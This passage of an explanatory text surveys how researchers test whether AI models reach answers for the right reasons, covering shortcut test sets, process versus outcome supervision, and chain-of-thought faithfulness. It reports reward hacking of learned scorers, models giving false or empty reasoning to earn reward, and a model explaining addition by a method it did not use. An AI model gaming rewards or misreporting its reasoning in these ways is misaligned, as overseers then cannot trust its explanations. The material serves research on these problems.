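Examining the failures can also greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe an earlier project on the welfare benefit. An expert explained to a rule-learning program why it had misclassified particular claims. After six explanations, its rules were very accurate, apart from a slightly wrong distance threshold.

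Developers might ask a language model to write the dedicated cases but should check the boundary values. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined software tests written by language models. The tests included about 93% of the true-or-false values they should have covered, but only 24% of the negative numbers and 39% of the empty inputs. The models did well where the source code made the value obvious. For the welfare benefit, developers should check that the cases include claimants aged 59, 60, 64 and 65.

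### From tables of facts to language

Language is harder to test because nobody has a complete list of the conditions that make an answer right. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) instead starts from suspected shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. The broadest is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This usually works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The paper also tests two narrower versions of the shortcut. One is to answer yes when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". The other is to answer yes when the second sentence is a clause inside the first, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply "The artist slept".

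Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. All four models they tested were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, then a leading model, scored 84% on the ordinary test but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Online workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

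The training data had the same weakness as type A claims. It contained 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS.

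To see whether the models had only memorized the sentence patterns, the team retrained them with some patterns left out and then tested them on those. BERT handled some of the new patterns well. But it scored 0% on pairs where a passive first sentence implied the second, probably because the first sentence didn't imply the second in any of the passive pairs in its added training data. Retraining had removed one shortcut but apparently created another, which the team found only by testing on the patterns they had left out.

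HANS is now mainly of historical interest, but the method still works on recent language models. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", a close parallel to the welfare benefit. They work for Aethis, a company whose own rule engine competes with the models. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 61 of 68 scenarios under a fictional law on certifying spacecraft. All seven errors rejected applicants who qualified. The model was also wrong in all 70 reruns, ten per scenario, so chance can't explain the errors.

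A prompt written to fix this problem reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four, but it caused 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Retesting only the seven failures would have made the new prompt look like an improvement.

### Controlled changes to a problem

Another way to isolate a reason is to take a problem, change one thing and compare the answers. Some changes should alter the answer and others should not. A test set needs both kinds, because a model that never changes its answer passes every case where the answer should stay the same. Developers can also train on such pairs of problems, as "Training models to rely on causes" describes.

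Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built both sorts of test for criminal law. Replacing intent with negligence, or adding self-defense, should change the outcome, while changing the defendant's wealth or rewording the facts should not. One of their measures counts any change of verdict as a success, so a model could pass by switching from one wrong charge to another. They also check whether the model picks the correct statute, and I would give that measure more weight.

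In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made small changes to riddles that removed the trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days. They gave 30 such pairs to nine language models, ten times each. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered versions, they invented a trick.

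All nine models' scores dropped, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped much less than the others. None of the models used extended reasoning before answering, so the results may not apply to models that do. The team also had to revise its scoring because some real riddles had sensible literal answers and some altered ones had sensible inventive answers. Anyone who alters a problem has to work out the correct answers again, and there may be more than one.

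Test results depend heavily on the kind of change made to a problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) changed details such as names and numbers in 1,000 grade-school math problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning step by step, lost only 1.3 points. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant fact to graduate economics problems without changing the correct answers, and accuracy fell by about 12 points, both in models that reason by default and in those that don't. The second study used different models and much harder problems, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the type of change. But passing a test with new names and numbers doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore an irrelevant fact.

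### Limits of behavioral tests

Building a dedicated test set requires knowing the rules, or at least suspecting a particular shortcut. Bench-Capon noticed the missing age condition only because he had written it. If he had started from claims and outcomes alone, the four conditions his networks had learned would have looked like the whole law. Similarly, HANS can expose three shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues thought of, but it was not designed to find others.

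Testers need more cases when conditions interact. The welfare benefit requires every condition to hold, so six dedicated test sets cover each way of failing a single condition. With nested exceptions, the effect of one condition depends on another, so testers have to try them in combination. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. The ten facts in the Dutch law give 1,024 cases, which a computer can check in full, but the 32 factors in the model of Article 6 give about 4.3 billion. Testers then have to choose which combinations matter, and they may leave out one that the AI gets wrong.

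Tests can also leak into training data, especially once they are published. Fascendini and colleagues checked for leaks by giving each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asking it to continue. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorized a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. Altering cases therefore helps against leaks, but only until the altered cases are public too. Artificial domains have an advantage because a program can generate new cases for every test.

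A result also applies only to the version of the model tested, and users may not know when that version changes. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their spacecraft test in April 2026, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 10% to 1.5% under the same model name. An unannounced change could also make a model worse, so an organization that relies on an outside provider's model should keep its dedicated sets and run them regularly.

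Passing a test set shows only how the model behaves on the values tested. Steging and colleagues' age-and-gender test set for the full benefit used only ages that are multiples of five. A network that approved women from age 56 and men from age 61 would have scored 100% on it, but would have wrongly approved every 58-year-old woman who met the other five conditions.

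## Rewarding correct reasoning steps

A dedicated test set reveals a model's reasons only indirectly, through its answers. When a language model reasons in writing, developers can also use process supervision, which checks the steps and uses the results in training. (A correct step may still have played no part in producing the answer, a problem that "Checking that the written reasoning produced the answer" takes up.)

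### From written steps to a reward

The first task is to split the reasoning into steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on its own line. Each step then needs a label, which can come from people, sampling or a program.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is false or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. Their 1,560 annotated solutions gave 9,856 step labels. Human labels are good but slow and expensive to collect, especially when annotators must be experts, as *MM-PRM* (2025) points out.

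Sampling can label reasoning steps without human annotators. A program has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how many continuations reach the known answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the fraction that do as the step's label, so a step gets 0.75 if six of eight continuations succeed. The label estimates how likely the step is to lead to the known answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct.

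A deterministic checker is a program that checks each step with a reliable tool, such as a calculator, a chess engine or a logic prover. It always gives the same verdict on the same step. But it can only check certain kinds of claims, and the model has to write them in a form the program can read.

Developers usually train a process reward model on labels from people or from sampling to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution, so one doubtful step lowers the score. A deterministic checker can supply the reward without a process reward model.

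The scores then have two uses. In selection, the model writes many solutions and the developers keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring solutions more likely in the future. A typical reward is

R = R_answer + λ Σ wₖrₖ

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, rₖ is the score of step k, the weights wₖ add up to 1, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts. Setting λ to 0 gives outcome supervision.

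Here is a problem in which two errors cancel. A baker fills six trays with eight buns each and sells 20 buns. How many are left? The answer is 48 − 20 = 28. Suppose a model writes the three steps below. (The counts in the last column are made up.)

| Written step | Arithmetic checker | Person marking the first mistake | Continuations that reach 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 46 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 8 |
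| 46 − 20 = 28 | 0 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| So 28 buns are left | 1 | 0 | 8 of 8 |

Outcome supervision gives this solution a reward of 1, the same as a flawless one. Adding the checker's scores, with equal weights and λ = 1, raises this solution's reward to 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33 and a flawless solution's to 2.

The difference matters because many developers reward a solution according to how it compares with other attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes one such method, GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all reach 28, two soundly and two through the cancelling errors. Under outcome supervision all four get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the sound ones. With the step scores, the sound attempts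 get +1 and the others get −1.

Even with step scores, a model can earn more by reaching the right answer through luck. A model that multiplies correctly but then writes 48 − 20 = 26 makes only one error, but it earns 0 + 2/3 = 0.67, half as much as the model that made two errors and still got the right answer. It would earn more than that model only if λ were above 3.

The last column shows a worse problem, in which a false second step gets a perfect label because it leads back to the right answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) excludes such cases by assuming, as one of its two axioms, that any solution with an incorrect step has a wrong final answer. This is usually close to true in mathematics, so sampled labels often work well there. They are least reliable for solutions that are right for the wrong reasons, which matter most here.

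### Two early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They reported two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

In the table, "imitation" means training the model to reproduce human-written solutions. This is a form of process supervision because the model learns every step. An outcome scorer is a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

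| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
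| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on an outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows were almost equally accurate, but the one trained on final answers made many more reasoning errors. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

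The outcome scorer was trained only on final answers, but its judgments of individual steps agreed surprisingly well with the human step labels, matching them 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. As a result, one of the models with the fewest reasoning errors was trained on human solutions but no human step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They warn that these results may not hold outside mathematics, where bad behavior can make a highly rated outcome more likely.

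The reasoning error rates are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. So the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is too small to show a real difference, and even the gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is uncertain.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried process supervision on a much larger scale and on harder problems, from the MATH dataset. They gathered about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more useful, they mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model. Their final process reward model picked one solution per problem from many attempts, and 78.2% of its picks had the correct answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were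 right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The process reward model and the outcome scorer had been trained on different solutions, which confounded the comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators to label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large process reward model than from an answer check, probably because the answer check also marked solutions with bad reasoning as correct.

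This is good evidence that step labels help to find correct answers. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning behind those answers, because the researchers graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. They also never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but in the experiments only the scorer learned from step labels.

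OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics, and they may not extend far within it either. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step.

### Checking every claim in a chess analysis

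Chess allows a more direct test, because a program can check almost any claim a player might make about a position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose the best move in chess puzzles and justify it with claims that a program could check one by one. They call this method verifiable process supervision.

They began with a claim schema, a fixed form for the analysis. The model names several candidate moves and, for each one, writes:

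- whether it captures a piece, and which one
- whether it gives check
- whether it forces checkmate, and in how many moves
- who is ahead afterwards, measured in pawns
- the player's chance of winning
- the moves likely to follow

It then concludes that the move with the highest chance of winning is best. To teach this form, Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 sample analyses from positions already evaluated by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and trained the models to imitate them. This mainly taught the models how to lay out their claims. To train the models to make true claims, they used reinforcement learning on 50,000 puzzles.

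The reward has the same structure as the formula for the buns, plus a small term for correct formatting. R_answer differs slightly because it uses a separate neural network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so a good move that isn't the best still earns some reward. There are seven step scores, one for each kind of claim in the list and one for consistency, meaning that the chosen move is the one with the highest claimed chance of winning.

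For claims with numbers, the score depends on the distance d between the claim and the engine's value:

r = 1 if d ≤ δ
r = 1 − (d − δ)/(Δ − δ) if δ < d ≤ Δ
r = 0 if d > Δ

For the chance of winning, δ is 0.1 and Δ is 10 percentage points. An estimate of 87% therefore scores about 0.5 when the engine gives 82%. For the moves likely to follow, the model must get the first one right, and earlier moves count more than later ones.

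Some claims are much harder to get right than others, so Kim and colleagues adjust the weights during training. They keep a running average μₖ of the model's score on each kind of claim and update it after every training step:

μₖ ← (1 − α)μₖ + α × (average score in the latest batch)

The weight wₖ is then proportional to exp((1 − μₖ)/T), where T controls how sharply the weights differ. A minimum weight keeps any claim's weight from falling to zero. All seven claims started with a weight of about 0.14. The models soon learned to recognize checks, and the weight on that claim fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. The weight on predicting the next moves rose to 0.24.

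Kim and colleagues compared three versions each of two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B. One version had only the imitation phase, and the other two followed that phase with either outcome-only reinforcement learning or process supervision. The win-rate error is the average gap between the claimed and actual chance of winning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
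|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B, process supervision | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, process supervision | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

Outcome-only training made both models much better at choosing chess moves and much worse at explaining them. In one position, a model trained this way chose a check and predicted a forced checkmate in ten moves, with a winning chance of "over 99.99%", but no such checkmate existed. Process supervision produced equally good moves with far more accurate explanations.

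Some of the damage probably came from missing claims rather than false ones. If a model gave no winning chance for a move, Kim and colleagues counted the largest possible error. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had a win-rate error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0 after outcome-only training, which suggests that it had stopped stating winning chances. Dropping them would not have lowered its reward, and it still found the best move 54.6% of the time. Not every part of the reasoning got worse. Qwen3-8B got better at recognizing checks, from 0.651 to 0.936, perhaps because checks help in finding the right move in a puzzle.

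A model rewarded for accurate win rates unsurprisingly gives accurate win rates. It is more informative that this did not reduce accuracy. Qwen3-8B also improved in ways that the seven scores did not directly reward. It considered a larger share of the engine's top moves (0.441, against 0.302 after outcome-only training) and analyzed about three different moves per position instead of fewer than two.

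The adaptive weights seem less important than the checking. They did only a little better than fixed weights with 10,000 imitation examples, but cut the win-rate error from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points with a million.

### Arithmetic and formal logic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A program checked whether each written calculation was correct and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

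| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Outcome-only | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Process supervision | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Again, the two kinds of reinforcement learning gave nearly the same accuracy. After outcome-only training, more than a third of the final answers did not match the reasoning above them. The calculations themselves got slightly better, though, so the paper's summary goes too far when it reports that outcome-only training degraded the arithmetic. (It did so in a second experiment, with a version of the model that had not learned to reason at length.)

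A model can also easily earn full marks from this checker with correct but irrelevant calculations. In the bun problem, "20 × 8 = 160" would earn full marks even though it has nothing to do with the question. To check whether a step belongs in the argument, a program needs information about what the step is supposed to follow from.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, built such a checker for logic puzzles. Their method, PRoSFI, has the model write each step in ordinary language and then record it in a fixed format with four parts: an identifier, the earlier statements it depends on, the new conclusion in formal notation, and the rule of logic that it uses. A prover, a program that tests logical deductions, then checks whether each conclusion really follows from the statements listed.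 The reward has four levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

A solution that reaches the right answer through two cancelling errors would get 0.3, which is more than an honest mistake that leads to a wrong answer would get, but much less than a sound proof would.

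The team trained a model with seven billion parameters on only 769 puzzles. On the hard test puzzles, outcome-only training raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share of puzzles it answered correctly with valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. With PRoSFI, accuracy was 93.0% and that share was 76.1%. About a quarter of the correct answers had valid reasoning after outcome-only training, compared with more than four-fifths after PRoSFI. The benefit carried over to unfamiliar puzzles, where the share with valid reasoning rose from 11.9% to 56.1%.

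The training puzzles probably made outcome supervision look especially bad. The answer to each was either true or false, so a worthless argument could reach the right answer half the time. Arithmetic problems have many possible answers, so a worthless argument is less likely to reach the right one by luck.

A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, because having people read every solution would have taken too long. The outcome-only model wrote in free prose, while the PRoSFI model wrote in labeled steps, so some of the gap may come from the format. Labeled steps could make the reasoning easier for the judge to follow. A verified solution also isn't always sound, since the formal statements may leave out part of the argument in the text.

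The fixed format was important for another reason. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to write complete proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, few of the proofs passed. Those that did often consisted of a single general-purpose command that bore little relation to the model's explanation. (For computer-checked proofs as a way of judging mathematical reasoning, see "Scientific laws and mathematical proofs".)

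### Could final answers teach the same thing?

Step labels are expensive. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, in one important sense, a model can learn as much from outcomes as from step labels.

They consider solutions of H steps in which each step has a true reward. Under process supervision, the learner sees every step's reward. Under outcome supervision, it sees only their sum. Their method looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. The question is whether these estimates remain accurate for a new model that writes different solutions. Let J be the average total reward that the new model would truly earn, and Ĵ the average according to the estimates. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p,

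|Ĵ − J| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/p) / n)

Here n is the number of solutions in the data and N is the number of candidate reward functions. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a given step in a given situation to how often the data include that step. The error shrinks as n grows, and longer solutions require more data, but not exponentially more. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so outcome supervision is no harder in this respect.

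The result is surprising because a correct total can hide errors in its parts. If an estimate is one point too high for the first half of a solution and one point too low for the second half, the total is still right. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same intermediate situation. When many first halves lead to that situation and many second halves start from it, errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

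But the theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. Suppose the true reward for each step in the bun problem is one-third if the step is valid and zero if it isn't. The solution with two errors should then total one-third, but an answer check gives it 1. If Jia and colleagues' method learned from such scores, its step rewards would measure how much each step helps to get an answer accepted. The theorem covers only earning reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the steps are sound. Collecting more answers doesn't help, for the same reason that more X-rays from the same hospitals would not have corrected the pneumonia network.

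The guarantee may also be weak for language models. If a "situation" includes everything the model has written so far, two different solutions hardly ever share one, and C can be enormous. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related training method. It would also affect process supervision, so it doesn't favor either side.

Their second proof, which is relevant to sampled labels, shows that using the chance of eventual success as the reward for each step can train a worse model, but using the change in that chance is safe. In the bun problem, suppose seven of eight attempts succeed from the start. The first error lowers the success rate to one in eight, a change of −6/8. The second error raises it to eight in eight, a change of +7/8. Rewarding these changes would be right for a model that only needs to give correct answers, but the second error would get the highest reward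 even though it is a false step.

The theorem and the experiments largely agree. Jia and colleagues conclude that any performance gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information, and the gap in accuracy was small in the chess and logic experiments. Someone who needs only correct answers has little reason to collect step labels if a reliable answer check is available. The case for process supervision is strongest when the steps themselves have to be right, or when nobody can check the answer.

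### Why learned scorers are risky

DeepSeek decided against process reward models when it trained R1. The first version, R1-Zero, earned reward only for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company wrote that reward models based on neural networks were open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better at the task. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists two further reasons from DeepSeek's account of its failed experiments: a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge.

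The risk of hacking depends on how developers use the scorer. Every learned scorer makes some mistakes. If it only picks the best of several solutions from a fixed model, as in Lightman and colleagues' experiments, it will sometimes pick a bad solution that it rates too highly. In reinforcement learning, the model changes in response to the scores, so any style of writing that the scorer overrates becomes more common. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, the model can learn steps that "look correct" to the scorer without being correct.

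Kim and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced their chess checker with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that rated each analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The trained model often rambled, as if thinking out loud. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini treated self-questioning as a sign of careful thought. GPT-4o rated this model's analyses 2.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for the model trained with the checker. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge also made training take about 25% longer. GPT-4o-mini rated general qualities of the writing and had not been trained on step labels, so a good process reward model might have done better.

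DeepSeek had a similar experience with general questions, for which it did use learned reward models. It added the reward for users' preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking applies less to programs that check facts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes process reward models, which predict whether a step is right, from programs, which can check it. *LeanPRM* (2026) combines the two by training a scorer on labels from Lean. These labels are more dependable than labels obtained by sampling, but the scorer can still make mistakes on new text.

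Models can exploit programs as well. A chess model could improve its average score by analyzing one easy move several times, so Kim and colleagues counted only the first analysis of each move when they evaluated the results. DeepSeek's difficulty with defining a step also remains. Kim and colleagues got around it by designing a form for one kind of problem and training the models to fill it in, and somebody would have to design another for tax law or diagnosis. (Medical versions appear in "Clinical reasoning behind a correct diagnosis".)

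Models that correct themselves are also hard to score. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,282 pieces of written reasoning from small open models. On a set of MATH problems, models trained to reason at length reached the right answer in 40.8% of the cases where a judge had found a fault in their reasoning, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. If everything after the first mistake counts as wrong, a model gets no credit for noticing and fixing it, and may even learn not to express doubt. But a scorer that forgives every mistake followed by a correct answer would approve the bun solution. The percentages above include such cases, because lucky guesses were among the faults counted. A better rule would forgive a mistake only if the model explicitly withdraws it and the corrected argument is valid without it.

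### How developers trained reasoning models in 2026

Published accounts suggest that checking final results was still the standard approach for mathematics and programming in 2026. In an August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues describe the usual method as comparing mathematical answers with known solutions and running programs against tests. Kim and colleagues also describe rewards based only on the final answer as common, and give DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, as examples.

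Yang and colleagues describe using a mix of learned reward models, rubrics and language models acting as judges to score work without a single right answer, such as creative writing or open-ended questions. They warn that these scores become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. These are also the tasks where checking the answer is least able to replace checking the reasoning.

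Developers who avoid process reward models may still reward features of the written reasoning other than the correctness of its steps. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek rewarded the final R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, even though this slightly lowered its performance. A safety model also scored R1's full responses to some prompts, including the reasoning, for harmful content.

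## Checking that the written reasoning produced the answer

A model can give a sound explanation that doesn't describe how it got the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

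The school method gives 95, so checking its steps would not have shown that the model added differently. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations but had to find its own way of adding.

Claude gave this explanation after its answer, whereas written reasoning comes before the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can draw on everything before it, so the answer can come from the reasoning or directly from the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats faithfulness as a question of which route the information takes. To find out which route an answer took, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

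### Cutting, altering and replacing the reasoning

In the bun problem from the previous section, a sound solution has two steps, 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 20 = 28. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023, which would work like this:

- Cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. If it already answers 28, it didn't need the rest.
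- Change 48 to 58. A model that uses the written number should now answer 38.
- Reword the steps without changing their meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the steps with meaningless filler. If the model still answers 28, it didn't need what the steps said.

The results of altering a step are hard to interpret. A model that still answers 28 after reading an altered step that says 58 may have ignored the step, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Partly for this reason, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, mainly cut the reasoning short rather than altering steps.

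### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the first test into a score. Suppose the written reasoning has T tokens. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it has to answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

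where the sum runs from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and r with midpoint m,

JS(p, r) = ½[p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))] + ½[r ln(r/m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m))]

It is 0 when p and r are equal and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

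Suppose a model answers a question with four options, and the probability of its final answer is 0.25 after each of the first three tokens and 0.95 after the fourth, so it can only guess until the last token. The divergence between 0.25 and 0.95 is 0.293, so the causal importance is (3 × 0.293 + 0)/4, or about 0.22 nats. If the probability were 0.95 throughout, every divergence would be zero, and so would the causal importance.

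The score also depends on how long the model keeps writing after its answer is settled. If the first model adds four tokens of double-checking and the probability stays at 0.95, its score halves to 0.11, even though its first four tokens affected the answer just as much.

The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is enough to reach the answer without the question. A program deletes the final answer from the text, and a second model, the verifier, follows the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. "6 × 8 = 48, then 48 − 20" would pass, but "Work out the total and subtract what was sold" would fail because the verifier needs the question to supply the numbers. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

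Reasoning can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If Claude had written out the school method first but still found the sum by its own method, the text would have been sufficient but not causally important. Vague notes that the model relies on but nobody else can follow would be causally important but not sufficient.

### After training on final answers

Yu and colleagues used outcome supervision to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only on the kinds of puzzle where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

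The most extreme case came from another small model, Llama 3.2-3B. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the model wrote "reasoning process here" as its entire reasoning, copying the words from the instructions.

On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, however, outcome supervision raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues think this is because a model needs useful intermediate steps to do well on such problems.

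They tested two remedies. The first was a little supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, had a stronger model (OpenAI's o3-mini) write worked solutions, and trained the small model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers. Reinforcement learning on final answers then continued as before, with these results:

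| Worked solutions used first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at around 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

The second remedy needs no worked solutions and adds the causal importance or the sufficiency of each attempt to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome supervision alone. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but sufficiency still improved when Yu and colleagues scored the reasoning with any paraphrase of the question removed.

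The causal importance reward may have a loophole that this check doesn't cover. A model can earn more reward by answering worse when its reasoning is cut off early, even if its full reasoning is no better. The supervised remedy doesn't create this incentive, and it also improved accuracy, so it looks like the better choice for anyone who can get a few dozen good solutions.

### Easy problems and early answers

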